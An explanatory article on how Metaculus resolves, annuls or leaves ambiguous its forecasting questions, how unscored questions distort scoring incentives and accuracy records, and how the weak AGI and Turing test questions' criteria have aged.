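# Annulled and ambiguous questions on Metaculus, and what they mean for AI forecasting

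## How Metaculus resolves a question, and when it gives no answer

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and receive scores for their accuracy. Physicist Anthony Aguirre and astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded it. A user who gives an event a 70% chance enters 70%, revises the number as news comes in, and receives a score after the outcome is clear. The site combines its users' forecasts into a Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus resembles a prediction market, except that users state probabilities instead of trading. Its main subjects include science, health, geopolitics and artificial intelligence.

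Metaculus has to settle on an official answer, which it calls the resolution, before it can score forecasters. Sometimes it can't settle on one, either because nobody can establish what happened or because the question's wording does not fit what happened. It then resolves the question as "Ambiguous" or "Annulled" and gives no scores.

### From proposal to resolution

Any logged-in user can propose a question. Moderators appointed by Metaculus choose which proposals to keep and help edit them. The simplest questions are binary, answered Yes or No. One was about whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021, and it resolved as No because the rate fell below 5%. For a numeric question, forecasters spread their probability over a range of values. One on US jobless claims in July 2021 resolved as 395 thousand. Date questions work the same way, with dates instead of numbers.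 The answer can also fall outside the range. For a question about when SpaceX would fly its Super Heavy booster, the range ended on March 29, 2022. The booster had not flown by then, so the question resolved as "later than March 29, 2022".

Every question has resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide the answer. The page also has a background section, which only gives context. Admins occasionally need it to interpret an older question, but if it conflicts with the criteria, they follow the criteria.

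Forecasting on a question starts on its open date and stops on its closing date. The resolution date is when the author expects an answer, and it is often a rough guess. Default rules cover some details that authors leave out. A deadline with no time zone is in Coordinated Universal Time, and if the criteria specify only a month, the answer is the middle of that month. If the event happens before the closing date, Metaculus can change the closing time to an earlier point, when the answer was still uncertain.

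Only an admin, a member of Metaculus staff with the authority to do so, can resolve a public question. (For a handful of very important ones, Metaculus hands the decision to a named person or group, a Resolution Council.)

### Ambiguous or Annulled

According to its FAQ, Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous if reality is unclear, and annuls it if reality is clear but the question is not. In both cases forecasting stops and nobody gets a score, so the difference hardly matters to forecasters. It matters more to someone who looks up the question years later, since "Ambiguous" should mean that the facts were missing and "Annulled" that the question was at fault.

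In practice, the labels don't reliably show why a question went unscored, so one has to check the individual case. Until April 2023 Metaculus had only the Ambiguous label and used it for every question it could not otherwise resolve. Older questions still carry it, including several that Metaculus now gives as examples of annulment. The FAQ is also not entirely consistent. Its description of binary questions still gives Ambiguous as the outcome when the criteria were underspecified, though under the newer test those questions should be Annulled. A data source that disappears can lead to either label, depending on which passage one reads.

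### No clear facts

Metaculus once asked about the average price of a ransomware kit, the software that criminals buy to lock a victim's files and demand payment. The answer was to come from a Microsoft report, but Microsoft dropped the figure from it. The kits presumably still had an average price, but without a published figure Metaculus had nothing to score forecasts against, so it resolved the question as Ambiguous.

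Metaculus can resolve a question as Ambiguous even when the press covers the event heavily and forecasters are confident of the outcome. In March 2022, weeks into Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Metaculus users put the chance that Russian troops would enter Kyiv at 92%. *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022), a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared this with a nearly identical question on the prediction market Insight, which stood at 52%. The only difference the columnist could find was that Insight required two media reports and Metaculus one, which hardly seemed enough to explain the 40-point gap. Metaculus eventually resolved its question as Ambiguous because the facts were not clear enough to support either answer.

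### Underspecified wording

A question about nuclear fusion is the best example of one that failed although the facts were public. Mati_Roy (2020) asked Metaculus users to forecast a date in *When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?*, and 138 did. The question failed because physicists use "ignition" to mean at least two things.

Fusion "ignition" can mean self-heating, where the reactions warm the fuel faster than it cools and its temperature runs away upwards, or energy breakeven, where the reaction releases more energy than the experimenters put in. Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California claimed the first kind in a paper in *Physical Review Letters* before they had reached the second. According to Physics World's *National Ignition Facility's laser fusion milestone ignites debate*, the laboratory's chief fusion scientist, Omar Hurricane, said self-heating was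 the definition that counted and called breakeven "the next public relations event". On December 5, 2022, the laboratory got more energy out than it put in, and Scientific American's *Nuclear Fusion Lab Achieves 'Ignition'* reported that as ignition.

The question needed one date, but there were two candidates, each supported by reputable physicists. Even "breakeven" is imprecise, because the energy that reaches the fuel is far less than the energy the lasers draw from the grid. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous on December 16, 2022, eleven days after the experiment and about four months before it introduced annulment. Under the current rules, the question would clearly be annulled, because nobody disputed what the lasers had done. Another Metaculus question avoids the word "breakeven" and has a separate forecast for each measure of energy gain.

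The FAQ's example of Substack, the newsletter company, is probably more typical. The question was about Substack's index on Google Trends, Google's tool for showing how popular a search term is. The index is a score from 0 to 100, relative to the busiest moment in the period the user selects. A search over one year and a search over five years can give different scores for the same week, so the question has several correct answers unless its criteria specify the period.

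### Overturned assumptions

A clearly worded question can still fail because its author made a false assumption. Metaculus says authors typically assume that a data source will keep its methods, that an organisation will publish what it knows, or that an event will unfold in a certain way.

Metaculus resolved the question "Will Facebook implement a feature to explain news feed recommendations before 2026?" as Ambiguous. Its author had assumed that Facebook had no such feature, but Facebook had introduced one before the question opened. Metaculus contrasts this with a hypothetical question on whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030, which people would understand to mean a new detonation, despite the bombings of 1945. The Facebook question was instead about a first occurrence, which had already happened. Because the facts were not in doubt, the resolution looks like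 an annulment under the old name.

Other questions state the assumption in the title. Metaculus' *If there's a fatality from an offensive nuclear detonation by 2024* (2021) was about whether the Community Prediction would have stood above 20% for at least a day in the week before such a death. No such death occurred, so there was no week to check, and Metaculus annulled the question on January 1, 2024, with 87 forecasters. Metaculus' *Will a 'Turing Test' for plant-based meat be passed* (2021) depended on somebody conducting the test by April 2023. Metaculus annulled it that month, most likely because nobody had run a suitable test, and it was one of the first questions to carry the new label.

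Annulment is routine in a Metaculus format called the "conditional pair". It takes two existing binary questions, a parent and a child, and has users forecast the child twice, once assuming the parent resolves Yes and once assuming it resolves No. When the parent resolves, the system automatically annuls the forecast whose assumption turned out false. Because these annulments are part of the design, including them in a tally of annulled questions would greatly exaggerate how often question writers fail.

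Metaculus can also annul lopsided questions, which have a realistic path to Yes but none to No. This rule is mostly about incentives.

### Repairs short of annulment

Admins have other options, and the first is to clarify a question while it is still open. Metaculus treats this mainly as a matter of fairness, because users earn their scores over the whole time their forecasts stand. Someone who has spent a year forecasting on one reading loses out if an admin then announces a different one. A clarification is safest when the question is only a few days old, when the criteria contradict each other, or when the new text adds detail without changing the meaning much. If none of these conditions applies, the admin may have to leave the question unchanged and annul it at the end.

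If a question's source has become defunct, obsolete or inadequate, or is in error, admins will try to find a functional equivalent, but they may annul the question instead. The choice depends largely on the question's purpose. Someone who asks how many COVID-19 deaths there will be "according to the CDC", the US public health agency, probably cares about deaths and would accept another good count, while someone who asks for electoral votes according to the Electoral College wants only that body's number. Question writers can settle the matter in advance by stating that the question tracks one source regardless of its errors, or that it resolves as Ambiguous if the source disappears.

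Resolving a question is harder when the source still exists but has changed its method. Metaculus gives the example of the world homicide rate for 2021, which was 5.8 per 100,000 people in the *Global Study on Homicide* and 5.0 on the website Our World in Data, which used a different dataset. If Our World in Data switched to the other dataset, its figure would rise by 16% with no change in the actual number of homicides. When the question's criteria don't cover a change in method, admins use the new figures if they judge the change minor. If it is substantial, they generally use figures from the old method or from another credible source with similar estimates. If neither is available, they annul the question.

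Admins can also correct a resolution that was wrong. Some questions allow for this in advance. For example, an election question may resolve according to the media's first call and change if the final count differs. Other corrections fix mistakes. *Forecasting Newsletter for October 2022* (2022) reported that Metaculus had erroneously resolved a question on a nuclear detonation in Ukraine. The question seems to have been *Will at least one nuclear weapon be detonated in Ukraine before 2023?*, which is now resolved as No, with 735 forecasters and a Community Prediction of 1%.

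Users who spot a flaw in a question's wording can alert the admins in a comment. Metaculus requires stronger evidence for complaints about the criteria made after the question has closed, and for complaints about a resolution that admins have already made, unless somebody raised the problem while forecasting was open. This rule is sensible because, once the outcome is known, anyone with a bad score has a motive to claim that the question was ambiguous.

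### The text or the intent

These rules follow from how Metaculus reads resolution criteria, which it compares to a legal contract. Forecasters agree to the terms when they take part, and admins follow a reasonable interpretation of what is written. If two careful people reasonably interpret the same text differently, one of them will get a poor score through no fault of their own. The Community Prediction also gets worse, because it averages answers to two different questions. When the text gives no clear direction, Metaculus prefers not to score anyone.

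A drawback of this policy, according to a commenter on the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, is that it is not uncommon for a Metaculus question to have a fairly clear common-sense answer but resolve differently on what most people would call a technicality. The commenter saw some merit in both approaches.

The researcher David Manheim wants intent to count for more in resolving questions. Manheim's *Systematizing Epistemics* starts from accounting, where American standards rely on detailed rules and international ones lean more on general principles. Rules are predictable and suit situations where nobody trusts the person who decides, but they work badly when something happens that their writers did not foresee. Manheim argues that forecasters want clear rules, while readers of the forecasts want an answer to the question they had in mind. But a question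 meant to forecast COVID-19 cases in early 2020 could end up as a forecast of how fast governments rolled out tests.

Manheim gave an example in the discussion below *Systematizing Epistemics*. Suppose someone wants to know whether the US Congress will restrict straw purchases of guns, in which one person buys a gun on behalf of another. A question on whether the Democrats will pass the bill H.R.2280 with 51 votes in the Senate is clear, but it gives the wrong answer if Congress folds the bill into a larger one, if it passes a Republican version instead, or if the president vetoes the original. A question about "a bill such as H.R.2280" is closer to what the person wants to know, but much harder to resolve.

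One commenter there, who placed Metaculus well towards the rules end, thought uncertainty about how a question will resolve was a worse problem than an occasional answer that is only technically correct. Manheim then narrowed the proposal so that intent would decide between readings only where the wording is ambiguous. The commenter replied that people disagree about which wording is clear. They had seen a question that was completely unambiguous to them and its author but unclear to another forecaster. Such disagreement might not matter in a small group of like-minded people, the commenter argued, but Metaculus is open to everyone.

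The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Admins already follow intent when they replace a dead source with an equivalent one, or read "a nuclear detonation" as "the next nuclear detonation". The remaining disagreement is over what to do when reasonable people differ about what the intent was or whether the words are clear, and Metaculus has had such a case.

Metaculus' question *Will Russia order a general mobilization by January 1, 2023?* had 168 forecasters and a Community Prediction of 63%. On September 21, 2022, Vladimir Putin signed a decree announcing a "partial mobilisation". According to *Mobilisation in Russia* (2023), a study by the Warsaw research centre OSW, the defence minister spoke of 300,000 reservists with selected specialisations, but the government classified the section of the decree that gives the actual number. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous and now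 lists it among its underspecified questions.

A strict reading of the text gives a decent argument for No, because the question was about a general mobilization and the decree announced a partial one. But this reading lets the Russian government decide the answer by what it calls the mobilization, and the government has every reason to pick the milder word. If "general" instead describes how many people are called up, the question needs a threshold. Even a question with a threshold might have failed, because Moscow had classified the size of the call-up.

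Going by the author's intent does not work much better. Someone who followed the question as a gauge of escalation could resolve it Yes, because drafting 300,000 civilians was just what they had been worried about, while someone who had in mind a whole country on a war footing would resolve it No. Manheim's rule settles this only if the question's author wrote down its purpose beforehand, as Manheim recommends. Otherwise, an admin who "follows the intent" is guessing at it after the fact, and the guess affects 168 people's scores. The commenter's objection fits this case better than either theory of interpretation does, and leaving the question unscored was probably the least unfair thing Metaculus could do.

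## What an unscored question does to scores and incentives

Metaculus gives forecasters two main scores, and a question that resolves as Ambiguous or Annulled adds nothing to either. Usually this only wastes the forecasters' work on that question, but in a tournament it can also move prize money from one forecaster to another. If one answer is more likely than the other to go unscored, forecasters score better on average by entering a probability they don't believe.

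### The two scores

The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance, which on a binary question means 50%. If p is the probability that a user gave to the answer that turned out to be right, the score is

100 × (1 + log₂ p)

A forecast of 50% scores 0. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the question resolves Yes and −132 if it resolves No, because it implies only a 20% chance of No. Metaculus accepts binary forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible score is −897 and the best is +99.9.

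Wrong forecasts lose so many points because the score has to be "proper", meaning that people get their best average result by reporting what they really believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of someone who believes 80% but enters 90%. They would get +85 for a Yes and −232 for a No. Given their 80% belief, they should expect about 21 points on average, compared with about 28 for entering 80%.

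The Peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question. Metaculus takes the natural logarithm of the probability the user gave to the right answer, subtracts the same figure for each other forecaster, averages the differences and multiplies by 100. If only two people forecast, one at 80% and one at 40%, and the question resolves Yes, the first scores +69 and the second −69. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero.

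Both scores are averaged over the question's whole lifetime, counting any time before the user's first forecast as 0. So good forecasters who started early and kept a forecast standing tend to lose the most points when a question is annulled.

### A tournament example

In a tournament, Metaculus adds up each person's Peer scores and divides the prize pool in proportion to the square of that sum. Anyone with a negative sum gets nothing.

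In an invented example, a tournament has two questions, and only A and B finish above zero. A scores 60 on the first question and 40 on the second, while B scores 80 and 0. A's total of 100 beats B's 80, and because prizes are proportional to the squared totals, A gets 61% of the money and B gets 39%. If Metaculus annuls the second question, A's total falls to 60 and A's share to 36%. B, who did no better than average on the annulled question, now gets 64%. The swing is larger because of the squaring. If prizes were proportional to the totals themselves, A's share would have fallen from 56% to 43%.

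One annulment matters much less among 300 questions than among two. Annulments also shrink tournaments, and in small tournaments forecasters can improve their chance of a prize by distorting their forecasts. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others for a place in the top three. With five questions, distorting some forecasts could raise the forecaster's chance from about 13% to 17%. The gain from distorting a single forecast mostly disappeared in tournaments with more than about ten questions. Metaculus has since changed its prize rules, so these percentages no longer apply directly, but it still describes the current rules as effectively proper only for tournaments with enough independent questions, and only for the top quarter of forecasters.

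### When annulment distorts forecasts

Suppose the true probability of Yes is π. Admins will score the question with probability y if the answer is Yes and with probability n if it is No. A user who enters p can then expect a log score of

πy log p + (1 − π)n log(1 − p)

because an unscored question adds nothing. The best p is where the derivative is zero, so that πy/p = (1 − π)n/(1 − p). Solving for p gives

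p = πy / (πy + (1 − π)n)

This is the probability of Yes given that the question gets a score. It equals π only when y = n, unless the event is certain or impossible. The result is the same for the Baseline and Peer scores, since they differ only in scale and in terms that the user's forecast doesn't affect.

So a high annulment rate does not by itself reward dishonest forecasts. If Metaculus annulled half its questions by coin flip, the honest forecast would still be the best one, although users would have half as much reason to work on it. The best forecast differs from the honest one when the chance of being scored depends on the outcome, so that y and n differ. With π = 0.3, y = 0.9 and n = 0.5, the best forecast is about 44%. It earns about +1 Baseline point on average, while the honest forecast of 30% earns about −3. With n = 0, there is no penalty for going too high, and the best forecast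 is 99.9% however unlikely the event is.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) presents the general result, which also covers numeric forecasts. If the weight of a score depends on the outcome, the forecast that scores best on average is the true distribution multiplied by those weights and rescaled. Lerch and colleagues were concerned that the press judges forecasters mainly after disasters. In one simulation, they compared an ideal forecaster with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to every ideal forecast. Over all outcomes, the ideal forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. Over only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against the ideal forecaster's 1.35.

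The same thing can happen through timing. Sempere and Lawsen considered a question with a 10% chance of resolving Yes after two weeks and otherwise resolving No after a year. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, averaged errors over the time a question was actually open, so the first two weeks made up the whole score after a Yes but only 2/52 of it after a No. Putting y = 1 and n = 2/52 into the formula gives their result that someone who believes 10% should enter 74%. Metaculus avoids this by averaging over the question's scheduled lifetime and filling in zeros after an early resolution.

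### Questions that cannot resolve as No

The formula explains a Metaculus rule that seems perverse at first. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, admins should annul a question that has no workable way to resolve as No, even if the event happens and Yes would be easy to justify. Forecasters who predicted the event then earn no points for it.

If a question cannot resolve No, n is 0. If admins would still accept a Yes, y is above 0 and every forecaster's best entry is 99.9%. The only way to remove that incentive is to make y 0 as well, by annulling the question even if the event happens. Metaculus is mainly worried about later questions, because users who notice that such questions resolve either Yes or not at all will start to raise their forecasts on similar ones. This rule therefore works only if admins follow it even when the event is widely reported, which is when annulment will be hardest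 to defend.

Metaculus' *Will any prediction market cause users to lose at least $1M* (2020) covered losses from hacks, scams and wrongly resolved markets before 2023. Admins could have resolved it as Yes on the basis of one clear report. To resolve it as No, they would have had to investigate every prediction market or assume that no news meant no loss, although the press rarely covers these markets. They resolved it as Ambiguous, the only label then available for a question resolved neither Yes nor No.

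The question had 70 forecasters and a Community Prediction of 26%. If most of them had been exploiting the lack of a No resolution, the prediction would have been close to 99.9%. They may have answered honestly or assumed that silence would count as No. That rule would have been fine if the criteria had stated it.

A second case came from the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. The Metaculus question *Will any remaining FTX depositor withdraw any amount of tradeable assets* was about withdrawals before the end of that year. Admins did not have the details of FTX's withdrawals, so they could not confirm that nobody had withdrawn anything. The Community Prediction was 61.8%, with 30 forecasters, which is also far below the ceiling. In these two cases at least, the incentive doesn't seem to have had much effect.

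The question about Russian troops in Kyiv was different because it could have resolved No when it opened, but later could not. Metaculus' *Will Russian troops enter Kyiv, Ukraine before December 31, 2022?* required at least 100 troops to enter the city for a Yes. Some clearly did in February, and Metaculus thinks there were probably more than 100, but nobody could prove it. After that, the question could not resolve No even if no more troops entered that year, because the threshold might already have been passed. A second, better documented entry could still have produced a Yes, but Metaculus decided it couldn't leave the question open to wait for one. It resolved the question, which had 760 forecasters, as Ambiguous.

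This might help explain the gap between 92% on Metaculus and 52% on Insight, which *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* described as puzzling. Forecasters who believed 52% would report 92% only if a Yes was about eleven times as likely as a No to be scored. That isn't absurd for a question on which a No resolution had become almost impossible. But Metaculus users may instead have believed that the troops were already in the city, and the two numbers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

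By spring, forecasters had noticed the problem. On May 8, Metaculus (2022) opened a side question asking whether the Kyiv question would resolve ambiguously. It drew 28 forecasters and a Community Prediction of 50%, and it resolved Yes. A side question like this helps anyone using the main forecast. Suppose a question stands at 92%, has a 50% chance of going unscored, and its forecasters are all trying to maximize their scores. Then the probability of a scored Yes is 46%, and the probability of Yes in the unscored half is unknown. The true probability of the event could be anywhere from 46% to 96%.

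### Conditional pairs

The automatic annulments in conditional pairs don't cause this damage. In Metaculus's example, the parent question is whether it will rain today, and the child question is whether it will rain tomorrow. If it rains today, Metaculus annuls the forecast for tomorrow that assumed no rain today.

Wet days tend to come together, so this annulment is related to tomorrow's weather, which seems similar to the case where y and n differ. The best forecast is always the probability of Yes given that the question is scored. The "if dry" forecast is scored only if today is dry, so the best forecast is the probability of rain tomorrow given a dry today, which is what the question asks for.

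This no longer holds if the forecast influences the parent. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, an essay by the user dreev on the prediction market Manifold, gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy Apple's VR headset. They set up a market on whether they would be happy with it, and promise to cancel the market if the price persuades them not to buy. A trader who thinks the chance is only 10% has no good reason to push the price down that far. If the low price persuades the person not to buy, the market is cancelled and the trader earns nothing. If the price recovers and the person buys the headset and loves it, the trader loses money. The price therefore ends up too high, and the person gets bad advice.

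### The objection from Manifold

On Manifold, a market's creator normally resolves it, and resolving it "N/A" is equivalent to annulling it. This reverses every trade, including those of people who had already sold at a profit. Dreev's essay mostly argues against using it.

The main complaint is that people who expect a market to end in N/A have less reason to work out the right price, and those who did the work lose their reward. N/A can also be a way to cheat. Dreev imagines a creator who bets heavily on Yes in a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas. If none arrive, the creator questions whether "aliens" was properly defined and suggests that refunding everyone would be fairest.

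A commenter described a subtler version, in which a trader notices an ambiguity and, instead of asking about it, bets on whichever side pays more, planning to demand N/A if the ruling goes the other way. This gives the trader a free bet and leaves all the risk with someone who read the text correctly. Dreev concluded that a trader's demand for N/A is a strong sign that the market shouldn't get one. In May 2024, Manifold announced, as quoted by Astral Codex Ten, that creators would no longer be able to resolve markets as N/A "in the typical case", because doing so claws back profits.

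Some of this doesn't apply to Metaculus. Its admins, rather than the question's author, resolve the question, so the aliens trick would need their help. Nobody can cash out early, so there are no profits to claw back. Metaculus also requires stronger evidence for late complaints, a rule aimed at the trader with the free bet. But forecasters can still lose a reward, as A loses 40 points in the tournament example.

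Metaculus' argument that annulment is fairer to careful readers is convincing when two readings are about equally good, because the score would then mostly measure luck in guessing what an admin would decide. The argument is much weaker when one reading is clearly better and the other merely possible, because annulling then protects careless readers and hurts careful ones. When enough people lose points on a question, someone can nearly always find a second possible reading of it, so the Manifold objection is a good reason to set a high bar for annulment.

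Complaints could also bias the forecasts themselves. A surprising outcome gives more people bad scores and a motive to find fault with the wording. If Yes has a 30% chance, and complaints lead admins to score 80% of Yes outcomes but 95% of No outcomes, the best forecast is about 27%. The effect is small, but it pushes forecasts towards what the majority already thinks.

Dreev and Metaculus agree more than one might expect. Dreev's general principle is that N/A should be equally likely in every world the market is meant to distinguish, which is the condition y = n. Dreev also accepts N/A when the criteria provide for it in advance, or when a mistake in the criteria makes every resolution unfair to someone.

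Unlike a binary question on Metaculus, a Manifold market can resolve to a probability, such as 75%, as a compromise between Yes and No. A partial resolution might have suited the question on Russia's mobilization, although forecasters would then have argued about the percentage.

### What accuracy records leave out

Statistics on forecasters' accuracy also leave out unscored questions. In 2023 Metaculus reviewed its record on AI, using 64 binary questions and 88 numeric or date questions that had resolved. On the binary questions, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207. (The Brier score is the average squared error, so lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.) The review did not say how many AI questions had gone unscored. *FutureEval Spring Results*, on Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament for forecasting bots, reports that Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions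 and scored the other 297.

Outside research that uses Metaculus questions has the same gap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting errors by AI models and people, used 568 binary Metaculus questions and excluded ambiguous resolutions. There was little alternative, since an unscored question has no official answer to compare a forecast with.

If questions were annulled at random, the only loss would be a smaller sample. But if admins score 90% of Yes outcomes and 50% of No outcomes, as in the earlier example, about 44% of the scored questions with a true probability of 30% will resolve Yes. Forecasters who honestly said 30% will appear to have forecast too low, while those who said 44% to exploit the rule will look perfectly calibrated.

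A few unrepresentative questions can matter even in a large dataset. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) examined 435,259 Metaculus forecasts on 2,018 events, collected in August 2024. Thirty-five of the events, under 2% of the total, had scheduled resolution dates still in the future. They were included only because their outcomes were already known, while similar unresolved questions were missing. The paper demonstrates the bias by comparing calibration with and without those 35 events. Annulment creates a similar selection problem by removing questions rather than adding them.

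The more worrying possibility is that unusual events tend to leave questions without a clear resolution. Question writers set criteria for the outcomes they can imagine, and they had not imagined a "partial mobilisation". Forecasters probably also do worst on outcomes that nobody imagined, in which case the published records overstate their accuracy. Researchers could test this on annulled questions, where the facts are known, by scoring the old forecasts under each reasonable reading and checking whether the overall record gets worse.

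## The AGI and Turing test questions

Metaculus' best-known AI question is about when somebody will publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on January 18, 2020, and is scheduled to close in 2200. (The author is presumably Anthony Aguirre, the site's co-founder.) People often quote its median forecast as a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the same range of intellectual work as a person. On October 26, 2026, the question was still open, with about 1,800 forecasters and a median of September 3, 2027.

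The criteria looked concrete in 2020, but they now work poorly. Metaculus could annul the question, clarify it or leave it unchanged, and each option has drawbacks.

### Four tests for one system

An early copy of the criteria, Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), requires a single system that can do all of the following:

- Pass a Turing test reliably. The test has to be "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". In a Turing test, a judge chats by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest of this kind.
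- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret, such as "The vase didn't fit in the box because it was too small."
- Reach the 75th percentile of students on the maths section of the SAT, the US college admissions test, using only images of the pages. In 2016 that took a score of 600.
- Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

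The system also has to be "unified", so a developer can't just combine a chatbot with a game-playing program. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or describe its progress during the game.

The requirement that a single system meet all the criteria is easy to forget. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick cited a post by Stefan Schubert that credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. Those are three different models, so they don't meet the requirement. Newer models can probably pass all three tests, but someone still has to run them on the same system. The Winograd criterion is the least disputed of the four. Its one difficulty is the word "robust", which means that a good score on the small original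 set may not be enough.

Metaculus can resolve the question after a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system meets the criteria, so a company's press release could be enough. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote. The answer is the date when the system and its capabilities first became public, even if the ruling comes much later.

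Metaculus' later guidelines advise against giving question authors this kind of authority. Here the author has one vote and picks the other two voters. Admins would still have to enter the result, and it isn't obvious what they should do if they disagreed with the vote, since forecasters were told it would decide the question.

### The Loebner problem

The Loebner Prize dropped its judges in 2019 and then ended. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a post from May 2023, reconstructed the older format from archived pages. In each of the four rounds of the finals, four judges each spent 25 minutes questioning one bot and one human. A bot had to fool half the judges to win silver. The post called this the hardest of the four criteria, because a judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. At the time, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that a system would meet all the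 criteria by July 2024. The post found that hard to imagine, and no system met them all by then.

The post also pointed out that even a perfect bot would sometimes lose by chance. If the four judges can only guess, each picks the bot as the human half the time, and the chance that at least two do so is 11/16, or about 69%. A perfect bot would therefore miss the silver medal almost a third of the time, so it is hard to say what passing "reliably" means.

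GPT-4.5 is the obvious candidate for a model that has passed the Turing test. Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) had participants chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. With the same instructions, they picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate for the humans. They picked GPT-4o 21% of the time, slightly less than the 23% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

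The persona probably mattered because answers that show too much knowledge can reveal that a chatbot isn't human. Steve Worswick, whose bot Mitsuku won the Loebner bronze medal in 2018, noted that someone who gave you the exact population of Norway wouldn't seem very human.

The phrase "of the type" can be read two ways. If it means a text chat in which the system fools at least half the judges, GPT-4.5 passed in 2025. But it could also mean a test as hard as Loebner's, where the judges were experts and had 25 minutes. Such judges are much harder to fool than study participants with five minutes.

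Later evidence doesn't settle the matter. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test in Finnish, a language and culture the researchers had expected to make imitation harder. Over 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, and the model met the preregistered pass criterion. But with so few games, judges able to spot the model about two-thirds of the time could plausibly have produced the same result.

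Judges can also easily identify commercial models by making requests that the models refuse in a way people don't. Asked how to make chemical weapons, a model may give a stiff lecture, while a person may make a joke. A developer could train a model to respond more like a person, but AI companies have little reason to build a system just to pass a Turing test, and the criteria require one that actually passes.

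The end of the prize also affected a much smaller question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), which opened on Metaculus two years after the last contest. It drew five forecasters, whose median was July 2031, and Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous on March 14, 2025. Annulled looks like the right label, because the facts were clear and the author had wrongly assumed that the prize would continue. Metaculus had also been annulling questions for almost two years by then, so that label was available. Ambiguous makes sense only if the admins thought somebody might revive the prize.

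Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* drew 791 forecasters and had a Community Prediction of 60%. As of December 2024, it had closed and was waiting for admins to resolve it. Its title refers to a kind of test instead of a medal, so the end of the prize doesn't necessarily prevent the question from being resolved. But admins still have to decide what counts as silver, and the GPT-4.5 result, published in March 2025, is an obvious candidate for a Yes.

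### SAT exams in the training data

The early text of the weak AGI question allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, presumably so that the system would have to work out the answers instead of reciting them. Companies train large language models on so much of the internet that the data almost certainly includes more than ten, and they rarely disclose enough about the data for anyone to check. Taken literally, the limit could have disqualified every leading model, whatever its score.

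Later versions of the question omit the limit on training data. This is sensible, but it makes the criterion easier to meet, so it goes beyond the clarifications that Metaculus normally considers safe on an old question. The change disadvantaged anyone who had read the text correctly and forecast a late date because of the limit.

### Montezuma's Revenge

In September 2026 the investor Joey Krug posted OpenAI's Astra model playing Montezuma's Revenge. He doubted that this met the detailed resolution criteria, because the model often paused to reason.

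Whether the pauses matter depends on what "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play" means. It could limit how much game experience the system gets. AI systems often practise on sped-up or parallel copies of a game, and "equivalent" would convert that practice into hours. At 60 frames per second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames. The game doesn't advance during a pause, so on this reading the time a model spends choosing its moves doesn't count. Alternatively, the system may have to play live, as a person would. The requirement for standard controls gives this second reading some support, since the original Atari console had no pause button.

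A limit on experience fits the wording better, because "equivalent" would add little if all the play had to be live. A careful forecaster could still have read it the other way.

The criterion has other gaps. A model's training data may include walkthroughs of the game, and the criterion doesn't bar developers from training the model on very similar games before the 100 hours begin. The model also needs a harness, the software that controls its inputs, memory and available actions. A harness that draws a map of the rooms would arguably give the model more than visual inputs.

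*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post on OpenAI's computer-using agent, described the weak AGI question as "resolved in spirit" since GPT-3 and Agent57, a DeepMind system that plays Atari games. The author thought only the game and the unified-system condition were keeping it open. But GPT-3 is a language model separate from Agent57, and the condition excludes combining separate systems in this way.

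On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a trader gave the same two requirements as reasons to bet No, although the market didn't use Metaculus' criteria. It was to resolve according to whether industry experts agreed that weak AGI had arrived, and another commenter refused to bet because they considered industry experts biased.

### The general AI question

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on August 23, 2020, with harder criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies the Metaculus question, has an older version of them. In that version, the Turing test lasts two hours, participants can exchange images and audio as well as text, and judges are told to ask difficult questions that favour the humans. The system must also be able to control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of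 a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions.

The other two criteria are benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the system must average 90% and score at least 75% in every subject. On APPS, a set of programming problems, it must solve 90% of the interview-level problems with its first answer.

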